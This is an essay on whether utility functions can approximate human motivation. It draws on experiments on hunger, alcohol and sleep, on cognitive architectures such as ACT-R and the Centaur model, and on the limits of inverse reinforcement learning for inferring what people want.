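Monkeys seem to choose more consistently when hungry. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every pair of five foods, such as banana and white bread, under three feeding schedules. He counted how often their choices went in a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. A monkey choosing at random would do this 25% of the time. The marmosets did it 15.8% of the time when sated and 5.4% when hungry (p = 0.039).

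Each monkey's favourite foods were much the same whether it was hungry or sated, although a sample of six animals with 20 choices in each state was too small to detect anything but a large change. Sated monkeys also left both foods uneaten in 10% of trials, compared with under 1% for hungry monkeys, so they probably just cared less about which food they got.

A utility function can represent the effect of hunger with a single state variable. In the model by van Swieten and Bogacz, need multiplies the value of food. Suppose hunger doubles Ana's utility for every dish, so that cake rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and salad from 0.8 to 1.6. With the noise still at 0.5, she picks cake 69% of the time instead of 60%. Her ranking hasn't changed, but she chooses according to it more often.

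### Alcohol and sleepiness

Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013), in *An expected utility maximizer walks into a bar*, tested people who were drinking in a bar. Those well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people did. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which expected utility theory requires and GARP does not.

Men's willingness to take risks did not vary with their blood alcohol level. Women were more cautious than men at low levels but took more risks as the level rose, and their estimated preferences matched men's at nearly twice the driving limit. The experimenters did not assign how much each person drank, so the women who drank most may have been bolder to begin with.

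*Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences* (Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie, 2014) avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to a session at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. All 202 participants were naturally most alert either in the morning or in the evening, and 88 came at their less alert time of day. These 88 reported being sleepier than the others. Each participant divided tokens between two accounts 50 times.

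The index was above 0.9 for 83% of the sleepy group and 78% of the alert group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups this size, sleepiness could still have lowered the share by about six percentage points without the experiment showing it. Both groups put more tokens in the more expensive account about a third of the time, which is a poor choice when the accounts are equally likely to pay out.

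Sleepy people took somewhat more risk. On average, the guaranteed sum they would have accepted instead of a gamble was higher by 4.4% of the gamble's average payout. When Castillo and colleagues kept only people who were almost perfectly consistent, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Geysen and colleagues, who kept men awake all night, found no credible increase in risk-taking, so this effect is also uncertain.

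Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) list further studies in which people's choices often satisfied GARP despite sleep deprivation, drugs or acute stress. They also warn that preferences measured in one state may not hold in another, and these consistency scores don't rule that out. Ana could be consistent within each state yet contradict herself between them, as she did on Monday and Friday. Most of these experiments compare scores within each state, so they support a utility function for each state rather than one fixed function. Their budgets also contain no decoys, the options most likely to produce the attraction effect.

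### Stability over years

A utility function is more useful if it stays the same long enough to forecast with. In 2025, Bagaïni and colleagues published a meta-analysis of how stable people's attitudes to risk are over time, covering 358 measures and nearly 580,000 people. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks, and of how often they did risky things, were more stable than their choices in experimental tasks. Stability also varied with age and the kind of risk, such as investing or drinking.

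The measures agreed poorly. Someone who avoids gambles in an experiment may still drive fast or change jobs often. So if we estimated a single number for Ana's attitude to risk from her choices between gambles, we probably couldn't use it to predict much about her other decisions, or even about the gambles she would choose in ten years' time. Some of the instability comes from choice noise, since a short experiment measures preferences imprecisely even if they never change. Choices can be more stable over shorter periods. In the Tel Aviv experiment, the shares of money gambles people chose in two sessions a week apart had a correlation of 0.68, although they were hungry in only one session.

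Everyday behaviour can vary greatly from hour to hour and still be stable on average. In three studies published in 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson asked people several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were behaving, such as how talkative or organised they were. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. But the differences between people's averages were almost perfectly stable, as was the amount each person varied.

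Averaging can produce this pattern even when single moments are hard to predict. If people's talkativeness at one moment correlates at only 0.3 with their talkativeness at another, their averages over two sets of 40 moments correlate at about 0.94. Similarly, a fixed utility function might predict what share of Ana's lunches this year will include cake but predict today's lunch badly. Fleeson also found that people who reacted more strongly to their surroundings varied more in how outgoing they were, so a state-dependent function could include some of the causes of hourly variation.

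### How much is there to predict?

A theory can forecast badly because it is wrong or because people are unpredictable. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan separate these explanations with a measure they call completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E$ is the average error of a forecast. The naive forecast is a simple baseline, and the best forecast makes full use of the information the researchers recorded. A theory with 100% completeness captures everything predictable from that information, however large the remaining error.

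Suppose again that Ana picks cake on 70% of hungry days and 50% of fed days, and is hungry on half of all days. We score a forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability of cake and her actual choice, counting cake as 1 and salad as 0.

| Forecast | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% (naive) | 0.25 |
| Always 60% (fixed utility function) | 0.24 |
| 70% when hungry, 50% when fed (best) | 0.23 |

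The fixed utility function is 50% complete, meaning that it removes half of the prediction error that the best possible forecast would remove. Even that forecast leaves most of the error.

Completeness depends on what the researchers recorded. If nobody had noted whether Ana was hungry, the best possible forecast would be 60% every day, and the same fixed function would be 100% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one version of prospect theory was about 95% complete at predicting the guaranteed amount of money people considered as good as a lottery. Prospect theory modifies expected utility theory by, among other changes, giving extra weight to small probabilities. The best forecast used only the prizes and their probabilities, so the result shows that little was left to explain about how people responded to those features. It doesn't show how much their mood or their last meal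 mattered.

### Large tests of choice theories

Experiments with a few dozen gambles may not reveal where a theory fails. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues therefore collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used neural networks, which can learn almost any pattern from enough data, to search for the best theory of each type:

1. In expected utility theory, the network could learn any utility function for money but had to weight outcomes by their actual probabilities.
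2. In the prospect theory version, it could also learn how people distort probabilities.
3. In a more general version, it could value each gamble in any way, provided that the value did not depend on the other gamble.
4. In the context-dependent version, the value of a gamble could also depend on the gamble it was paired with.

The context-dependent version predicted best. This is evidence against any theory that gives each gamble a single value, because training the networks had already involved a search for the best such values. But choices departed from utility theory in a fairly orderly way. Peterson and colleagues predicted them nearly as well as the context-dependent version did by using a model that switches between two utility functions and two probability weightings, depending on the pair of gambles.

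Some of the patterns in these data may come from how the researchers collected them. In 2024, Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on this online dataset learned to predict different choices from networks trained on laboratory data. The online participants chose more randomly, even when one gamble was clearly better, and adding noise to a network trained on laboratory data explained much of the difference. So a model can predict choices well across thousands of new gambles and still predict less accurately for people who are paying more attention.

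Later work suggests that theory remains useful even with this much data. In 2025, Plonsky and colleagues combined machine learning with a psychological theory in which people consider a gamble's average payout but also imagine a few possible results. The combination predicted choices better than dozens of existing theories and neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and it also predicted well in new experiments.

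Context also affects choices in games between people. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A neural network again predicted decisions better than the leading theories did. People's ability to find a good move, or to guess what the other player would do, depended on how complicated the game was. A utility function with one fixed level of noise would not capture this effect, but one whose noise rises with the complexity of the game could capture some of it.

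### Useful idealisation or outdated psychology?

Some critics think that utility theory is the wrong kind of model even where it fits people's choices. They regard it as folk psychology from the first half of the twentieth century, superseded by decades of research on real decisions. They compare it to epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motion without describing what moved them. On this view, an economist who wants to know how Ana responds to the price of cake should model her purchases directly, without deriving them from a utility function.

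In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends utility theory as an idealisation. He argues that a model should identify interesting and robust patterns, not get every detail right. Since people can maximise utility without calculating it, evidence that their brains use habits and shortcuts doesn't refute the theory. Habits and shortcuts may be reliable ways for people to get what they want most with little effort.

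Schwarz also argues that many well-known failures affect only a narrow version of the theory, in which people care about nothing but money and goods. An argument by the economist Matthew Rabin shows how badly that version can fail. Suppose Ana's utility depends only on her total wealth, each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last, and however rich she is, she refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Then, on average, a dollar in the next $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar in the last $10. Applying this again and again, even an unlimited win is worth at most

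$$11\left(\tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 110$$

times as much as one of her last ten dollars. The same reasoning in the other direction makes a loss of $100 at least 140 times as bad as losing one of those dollars. So she would have to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning a billion, which hardly anyone would do.

A broader utility function avoids this by including Ana's dislike of losing money, whatever her total wealth. It can also include her concern for fairness, risk or regret. Critics could reply that the theory survives only because we keep adding to it, but we can test whether her dislike of losses predicts her choices in gambles we haven't offered her yet.

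Schwarz accepts that other failures are harder to accommodate in a utility function. Offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, most people would fail, although they only have to say "181 and 457". An ideal agent would know the answer, because it follows from simpler facts she already knows. People also forget to buy soap when they go to the shop for it. Assigning these people different utilities would misdescribe their mistakes, since they wanted the money and the soap all along.

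How an outcome is described causes a similar problem. When 1,000 people are in danger, an act that saves exactly 600 of them attracts more support if experimenters mention the 600 survivors than if they mention the 400 deaths. A utility function could fit these choices by giving value to the wording itself, but most people would deny that they care about it. Schwarz thinks it more likely that each description draws attention to only part of the same outcome. If so, a better model needs to include what people notice as well as what they want.

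## Models of the whole cognitive architecture

A choice depends on what a person notices and remembers as well as on what she wants. Most of the models covered so far deal with one of these at a time. A cognitive architecture combines them in one computer program, where a change in one part can affect the others. If context changes choices mainly through such interactions, a utility function with a few extra variables may not be enough to approximate motivation.

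### The case for modelling the whole

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained in his 1973 paper "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win" that psychologists found one phenomenon after another and asked an either-or question about each, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that the answers would ever add up to a theory of the mind, and he suggested writing single programs that could perform many different tasks.

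In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues quote a later version of the argument, from Newell's 1990 book. Newell argued that any behaviour has causes in much of the mind, so a theory of one part "flirts with trouble from the start". But he also granted that some parts work independently of others, and that this helps make a complete theory simple enough to use.

His worry applies to Ana's lunch. Suppose one experimenter finds that hunger raises her chance of choosing cake from 60% to 73%, and another finds that being late lowers it from 60% to 55%. Adding both changes to the original 60% gives 68% for days when she is both hungry and late. But if hunger adds 0.3 to cake's utility and being late doubles her choice noise from 0.5 to 1, she picks cake on 62% of those days. Both experiments' percentages are correct, but they don't show how the effects combine.

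### One decision in ACT-R

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is one of the most widely used architectures for modelling people in detail. In the 2004 version that Anderson and colleagues describe, separate modules handle vision, memory, goals and hand movements. Each module puts its result in a buffer, which holds one item at a time, such as the object a person is looking at. A central system reads the buffers and carries out one if-then rule about every 50 milliseconds.

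Simplified, ACT-R would produce Ana's choice of lunch like this:

1. The goal buffer holds "get lunch", and the visual buffer holds the cake in front of her.
2. A rule asks memory for a good lunch she has had here. Memory returns one only if its activation is above a threshold.
3. The program finds every rule whose "if" part matches the buffers. One might be "if the goal is lunch and I see cake, take the cake". Another might be "if the goal is lunch and I remember a good salad, ask for salad".
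4. The program adds noise to the utility of each matching rule and carries out the rule with the highest total.
5. When a reward arrives, the program updates the utilities of the rules that led to it.

The activation of a memory $i$ is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

Here $B_i$ rises each time she uses the memory and fades as time passes. The sum covers the items in her current goal, where $W_j$ is how much attention item $j$ gets and $S_{ji}$ is how strongly it brings the memory to mind. The chance of recall is

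$$P(\text{recall}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - A^*)/s}}$$

where $A^*$ is the threshold and $s$, usually about 0.4, is the noise in memory.

Suppose Ana's memory of a good salad is at the recall threshold, so she recalls it half the time. Then a sign reminds her which canteen she is in. If the canteen gets half her attention and is linked to three memories, typical ACT-R values add $0.5 \times (2 - \ln 3) \approx 0.45$ to the activation of each. Her chance of recalling the salad rises to about 76%.

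When several rules match, the choice among them follows a softmax function, with noise that Anderson and colleagues usually set at about 0.5. If the cake rule has a utility of 1.0 and the salad rule 0.8, she takes the cake 60% of the time when both rules match. When she doesn't recall the salad, only the cake rule matches. Overall, she takes the cake on 80% of days without the sign and 70% of days with it, although neither utility changes.

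The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* give the current formula for learning. After a reward $R$, each recent rule's utility changes to

$$U \leftarrow U + a(R - \Delta t - U)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between using the rule and getting the reward. The learning rate $a$ is 0.2 by default, according to *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial. Suppose the cake is worth 10 to Ana and she tastes it eight seconds after using the rule. The rule's utility rises from 1.0 to $1.0 + 0.2 \times (10 - 8 - 1) = 1.2$. If a slow queue adds two more seconds, it falls to 0.8 instead, although the cake tastes the same.

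Utilities in ACT-R belong to rules, not outcomes. Two rules that both end with Ana eating cake can have different utilities if one usually takes longer. This makes learning in ACT-R similar to model-free control. According to the course notes, no particular formula for learning these utilities has strong support from theory or evidence.

The 2004 version uses an older formula, $U = PG - C$, which is closer to ordinary expected utility. $P$ is the estimated chance that the rule will lead to the goal, $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C$ is the expected cost in time. Hunger could change $G$. If the cake rule has a 90% chance of ending in a satisfying lunch, the salad rule has an 80% chance and their costs are equal, doubling $G$ from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing cake from 60% to 69%. But the formula doesn't explain why lunch is worth 4, so the modeller has to get that number from somewhere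 else, as she would for a state-dependent utility function.

### What combining the parts has achieved

The best evidence for ACT-R concerns memory. In an experiment by Pirolli and Anderson, people practised for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They were slower when they had learned several facts about the person or place, and faster after practice. Anderson and colleagues took most of the model's settings from earlier work and estimated only two from these data. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.986, and it doesn't depend on those two settings because they only shift and stretch the predicted times.

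A model that runs several modules together can also explain results that a model of one module can't. In another experiment, people pressed a key to show where something appeared on a screen, and named the pitch of a tone aloud. The tasks took 279 and 445 milliseconds when done separately, and 283 and 456 milliseconds when done together, so they barely interfered with each other. In the ACT-R model, each task needs the central rule system only briefly, and the two tasks need it at different moments. The researchers built this model after seeing the data, so it didn't predict the result.

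Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe how Dario Salvucci gave the architecture the knowledge needed to drive a simulated car. A modeller can add knowledge of how to dial a telephone and use the combined model to predict how dialling affects driving. Two separate models would need an extra assumption about how the tasks interfere, but in ACT-R they interfere because they share the same eyes, hands and rule system.

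However, ACT-R's settings are less fixed than the memory result suggests. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for recall has varied substantially between models. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) argues that no single text defines the theory completely and that important parts, such as a rate of forgetting, change between publications without explanation.

Researchers also have lasting disagreements about the goals and structure of the whole architecture, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) found in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*. They covered 84 architectures, 49 of them still active, and estimated that about 300 exist. They also noted that programs built with an architecture often demonstrate only some of the abilities it is supposed to have. A model of Ana's lunch in ACT-R might use only three or four rules and a handful of memories, even though ACT-R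 is a very general language.

### Adding a body

A more basic limitation is that ACT-R, as Ritter and colleagues note, has no emotions and nothing corresponding to the limbic system, a group of brain areas involved in emotion and motivation. The standard version therefore leaves out hunger and mood, the influences that were supposed to show why we need a cognitive architecture.

Hunger is easy to add to a cognitive architecture. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, describes it as a simple controller, like a thermostat, that requires no beliefs or plans. It works much like the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. By contrast, Scheutz lists 11 possible components of wanting to win a research grant, including a belief that one hasn't won it yet, a sense of urgency and a set of plans. He also lists 12 roles that feelings could play in an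 architecture, and says researchers have worked mostly on the first few, such as choosing what to do next. They have paid much less attention to how feelings affect focus and memory, where a complete architecture should have the greatest advantage.

Christopher Dancy, Ritter and colleagues connected ACT-R to HumMod, a simulation of human physiology with thousands of variables. In 2015 they used the combined system, ACT-R/Φ, to model people doing subtraction under stress. The simulated level of adrenaline changed the amount of noise in memory. Compared with earlier ACT-R models, the new ones attempted more subtractions but made more mistakes, which was closer to how people performed.

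This is evidence that modelling a changing bodily state can improve an architecture's account of performance. But the task was arithmetic, so it doesn't test whether the model can predict what hungry people choose. A modeller studying hunger can use HumMod to calculate Ana's blood sugar in detail, but must still estimate from behaviour how much a fall in blood sugar changes her memory or the utilities of her rules, just as they must estimate the 0.3 that hunger adds to cake's utility.

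The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put needs at the centre of his architecture, PSI. Its agents need energy and water, but also company, certainty and a sense of competence. Needs affect behaviour in two ways:

- They create motives, whose strength is roughly the size of the need multiplied by the expected chance of satisfying it. The current motive gets a bonus, called the selection threshold, which stops the agent from switching constantly between activities.
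- They change how the agent thinks. Urgent needs raise its arousal, which makes it act faster but perceive and plan in less detail.

Suppose Ana is finishing a report, and her motive to finish has a strength of 0.40. Her hunger is 0.6 and she has a 90% chance of finding lunch, so her motive to eat has a strength of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The selection threshold is added to the strength of her current motive. With a threshold of 0.1, she goes to lunch because 0.54 is more than 0.50. With a threshold of 0.2, she stays at her desk because 0.54 is less than 0.60. A utility function can represent this with one extra variable for what she is already doing. The effect of arousal on perception is harder to include, because Ana may not notice the salad when she is aroused.

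Dörner's group had people and PSI agents play the same computer game, steering a robot around an island in search of supplies. The group reported broad similarities between them, and could make the agents behave like different kinds of player by changing their settings. This is a loose test because the agents have so many settings to adjust. If each of five needs has a growth rate and a weight, and three aspects of thinking each have a normal level, there are already 13 before counting memory or planning. Joscha Bach developed PSI further in MicroPsi, a framework for building software agents, which he described in a 2009 book. MicroPsi shows that the theory is precise enough to run as software, but a working agent is not evidence that people work the same way.

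None of these tests used ACT-R/Φ or PSI to predict how hunger or mood would change the choices of a new group of people. The simpler models in earlier sections have been tested against data on this question, with mixed results.

### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

A model can also cover many tasks without anyone specifying its parts. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published one such model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and gave it written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. They kept the original numbers fixed and added about 0.15% more, which they trained to predict each choice from everything earlier in the transcript.

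Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the original language model did, and better than the specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. Its average score corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

Three further tests used experiments outside the training data. One used a version of the game that van Swieten and colleagues had given to hungry people, but with a story about magic carpets instead of rockets and aliens. Another gave people three options instead of the two in the training version, and the last tested logical reasoning, which the training experiments did not cover. Centaur predicted people's choices well in all three. Its internal activity also helped predict brain scans, although the researchers had not trained it on any.

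Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and that it could give a response time of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or changed the instructions in several tasks and found that, in some of them, Centaur still predicted the original choices better than psychological models did. This suggests that it sometimes relied on patterns in people's earlier answers without using the task description.

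Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make whole series of choices by itself. Its behaviour differed systematically from people's, even though it was good at predicting their next choice. A model can easily predict the next choice well and still fail to generate a realistic series. Suppose Ana has the same lunch as the day before 80% of the time. A forecaster who always predicts yesterday's lunch is right on 80% of days but knows nothing about why she changes. If he had to generate a series of lunches without her record, he would repeat one dish forever, while Ana changes hers on 20% of days.

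Binz and colleagues had addressed some of these concerns in their original paper. When they let Centaur play several games by itself, its results resembled those of people. They acknowledged that the training data consisted mostly of experiments on learning and decision-making, and planned to add other areas. They also proposed using Centaur to improve theories that people can understand. In one example, they found choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple model didn't, and used them to revise the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. This is a good answer to the complaint that prediction teaches us nothing, although it makes Centaur a tool for finding a theory rather than a theory itself.

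I don't think accurate prediction is enough to make something a model of the cognitive architecture. The architecture consists of parts and their connections, so a model of it should let us predict what would happen if one part changed. If Ana's memory got worse, we could raise the threshold for recall in ACT-R and calculate a new prediction, but nobody knows which of Centaur's numbers to change. Centaur approximates motivation in the sense that it predicts choices, but its success is not evidence that it describes what drives them.

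It also has little bearing on hunger so far, because the transcripts mainly record instructions, options and results, not when people last ate. One could add "you have not eaten for 14 hours" to the start of a transcript and see whether the predicted choices shift by the right amount. If they did, the most accurate general model of choice would predict the effect of hunger without simulating a body.

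### Does economics need the inside of the head?

Economists have had a related dispute about whether to study the brain at all. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* against using physiological or psychological evidence to accept or reject economic models. Standard models describe choices, not how the brain produces them, so on this view a brain scan can't contradict them.

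An Econlib blogger (2006) agrees that a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their theories include claims that no set of choices could reveal.

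Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that evidence about the brain and the body can predict choices. His clearest example concerns ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. Researchers estimated this dislike from people's choices and found that it was weaker in those with less activity in one area of the brain. They extended the trend to zero activity and predicted a value of 0.85 on their measure for patients with damage to that area. The patients' choices later gave 0.82. A single close match could be luck, but the prediction was about people who weren't in the original data.

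Camerer also cites a study in which restaurant customers who drank alcohol tipped about two percentage points more, for example 15% of the bill instead of 13%. But he accepts that economists can describe this in their usual language, by saying that people value tipping more when they drink. He thinks this language can approximate many findings about the brain, but eventually becomes so awkward that borrowing terms from psychology is easier. That is a claim about convenience, and it doesn't imply that a utility function can't include the effect of alcohol.

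Bernheim (2009), in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making*, takes a position between the two. He writes a choice as

$$y = f(x, \omega)$$

where $x$ is what economists usually observe, such as prices and income, and $\omega$ is everything else, including the state of the brain. Economists mostly want to know how $x$ changes the distribution of $y$, so they treat $\omega$ as noise. If two theories of the brain imply the same distribution, an economist has no use for the difference between them. If they imply different distributions, she can compare them using ordinary data on choices.

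An accurate prediction can be useless if it relies on part of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Bernheim imagines a student who predicts which shoppers will buy milk by checking whether they reach for a carton. Predictions from brain activity just before a choice may have the same problem, since that activity is part of the choice. Hunger measured an hour before lunch doesn't have this problem. Bernheim accepts that measuring a changing bodily condition can improve a forecast for a particular moment, and gives several other ways such measurements could help.

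The strongest reason to model the brain's internal processes is to predict behaviour in new situations. Bernheim compares a person to a computer that makes choices. If we have seen it solve only some kinds of problem, we have to guess how it will handle others, but if we had its code we would know. Having only part of the code may not help, because the computer might use different subroutines for the new problems, or a second program might override the first when its answers become too strange. An incomplete model of the brain could therefore predict worse than a simple model of behaviour. Bernheim concludes that only experience can show which kind of model predicts better in new conditions.

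Bernheim's argument about partial programs supports Newell's view that studying one part of cognition is risky, but it also counts against existing cognitive architectures, because all of them are incomplete. ACT-R without emotions, for example, is a partial program in Bernheim's sense.

### Does the whole mind have to be modelled?

Even if the whole mind produces an effect, we may not need to model all of it to predict that effect, so the argument for a complete architecture isn't valid in general. Every molecule in a tyre contributes to its pressure, yet we can predict the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air, because the molecules affect pressure only through a few totals. We therefore need to know whether hunger and mood also affect choices through a few quantities that we can measure.

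Several small models suggest that utility functions sometimes approximate human motivation. On the days when Ana was hungry and late, a utility function with one variable for hunger and one for noise gave the correct figure of 62%. It had to represent both influences together, but not her memory or eyesight. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which uses only two bodily levels, thirst can reduce the value of food.

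Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built a model of intermediate size for artificial agents. One part can already pursue energy, safety and achievement, and scores each action on all three. Another part learns how much weight to give each goal in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted score. The researchers trained the second part only to keep the agent alive.

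In simulated worlds, the agent learned to seek energy in some situations and achievement in others, for example when no more energy was available. It survived better than agents with fixed weights. Liu and colleagues say this is not a complete model of human emotion, and they didn't test it on people. But the agent shows that a program can change its priorities in complicated ways even when the state affects only three weights.

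A defender of architectures can answer that small models are often hard to combine. For example, reward bases explain why salt-deprived rats approached the salt lever at once, but not why some full rats kept pressing for pellets. Models of stored values have the opposite problem, and neither kind of model includes a rule for which process controls the animal. We also can't predict how a hungry shopper responds to a decoy just by combining a model of how hunger changes value with a model of how a decoy attracts attention.

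I think this is the best argument for architectures, but it shows only that we need to model the connections between the parts that matter for a choice. If only pairs of Schwarz's 23 factors interact, for example, we need 276 numbers for each option (23 weights and 253 interactions). That is too many to estimate from Ana's lunches, but far fewer than the eight million in a full table, and most of the interactions may be close to zero.

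An architecture would justify its extra detail if it could predict those interactions without researchers having to measure each one, as the combined model of driving and dialling does for shared attention. For hunger, researchers could set an architecture's parameters using people's choices when they are hungry but unhurried, and when they are fed but late. They could then use both the architecture and a utility function with just two state variables to predict what the same people choose when hungry and late. If the architecture repeatedly predicted those choices better, including with new kinds of food, that would be good evidence that hunger affects choice through more mental processes than such a function can represent.

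## Inferring what people want from what they do

Even if a network like Centaur correctly predicted everything Ana ate, we wouldn't know whether the cake she eats at five o'clock is what she wants or a lapse from her plan to eat less sugar. If it also predicted any regret she felt at six, we would still have to decide whether the choice or the regret shows what she wants.

The problem matters to AI researchers who hope machines can learn people's goals by watching them. A machine that just predicts Ana's choices can only repeat what she would have done anyway. To help her do better, it has to identify which of her choices are mistakes.

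### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans describe a version that works roughly as follows:

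1. List the situations a person can be in, the actions she can take, and the chance that each action leads from one situation to another.
2. Record what she does in each situation.
3. Assume a rule that turns rewards into actions. Researchers often use softmax, applied to the total reward she can expect after each action.
4. For each candidate reward function $R$, calculate how probable her record would be under that rule.
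5. Combine this with how plausible each candidate seemed beforehand.

If $\pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that someone with reward function $R$ takes action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, the last two steps give

$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R)\prod_i \pi_R(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose Ana chooses cake over salad at seven lunches out of ten, and lunch has no later consequences. If we assume a noise of 0.5, her record is most probable when cake is worth about 0.42 more to her than salad. This answer depends on the rule in step 3, under which every slice counts as evidence that she wanted it, even if she took some of the cake against her own wishes.

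The method can work well when people mostly do what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field alongside a branch of economics that independently developed nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

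### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if a person follows the assumed rule exactly, many reward functions can fit what she does. In an extreme example, Rawat and Rust set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Softmax turns these logarithms back into the original probabilities, so the fit is perfect, but the rewards are generally not the true ones.

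Suppose cake is worth 1.0 to Ana and salad 0.8, but each salad comes with a stamp that gets her a coffee worth 0.4. Salad is then worth 1.2 in total, and with a noise of 0.5 she chooses it 60% of the time. A reward function that gives salad itself 1.2 and the coffee nothing predicts the same lunches. But if the canteen stops giving out stamps, the true function predicts she will choose salad 40% of the time, while the other still predicts 60%.

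In general, we can attach any number $h(s)$ to each situation and change the rewards to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} h(s')\,p(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

without changing the behaviour. Here $\beta$ is how much a reward one step later counts, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to $s'$. In the canteen, ignoring discounting, $h$ is 0.4 when Ana holds a stamp and 0 otherwise. This moves 0.4 of reward from the coffee to the salad. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this ambiguity doesn't come from any particular method of estimation, and that more data of the same kind can't remove it.

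Rawat and Rust cite a proof that we can identify someone's rewards up to a constant if we watch her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. We could compare Ana's lunches before and after the canteen ended the stamps. But the proof assumes we already know how she turns rewards into choices, and hunger makes that assumption doubtful.

### A complete table of behaviour

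Paul Christiano isolates this difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He assumes we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only have to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks researchers have made very little headway on the general problem.

Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate her. To do better than she does, a machine needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. He therefore calls this model of errors "the main affair". Existing models mostly treat errors as random noise, but he describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolved for reproduction. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than writing a complete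 model of their behaviour.

Machine learning doesn't offer an obvious shortcut, because we normally judge a model by its accuracy, and accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. The table would contain Ana's answer to "Do you wish you'd had the salad?" and the different answer she might give when hungry, or after we had asked about her health. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

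### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make a related argument mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. If her behaviour is $\pi$, we need a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

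Such a pair exists for every possible $R$, because we can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Suppose Ana eats cake when she is hungry and salad when she is fed, without exception. All of these pairs fit:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her eat cake when hungry and salad when fed.
- Her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and she plans perfectly. This is timtyler's method of turning any agent into a utility maximiser.
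- Her reward is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Preferring simpler descriptions of Ana doesn't rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Ana has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. But given a program for her behaviour, we can write each silly pair by adding only a few lines, so the silly pairs are close to the simplest possible.

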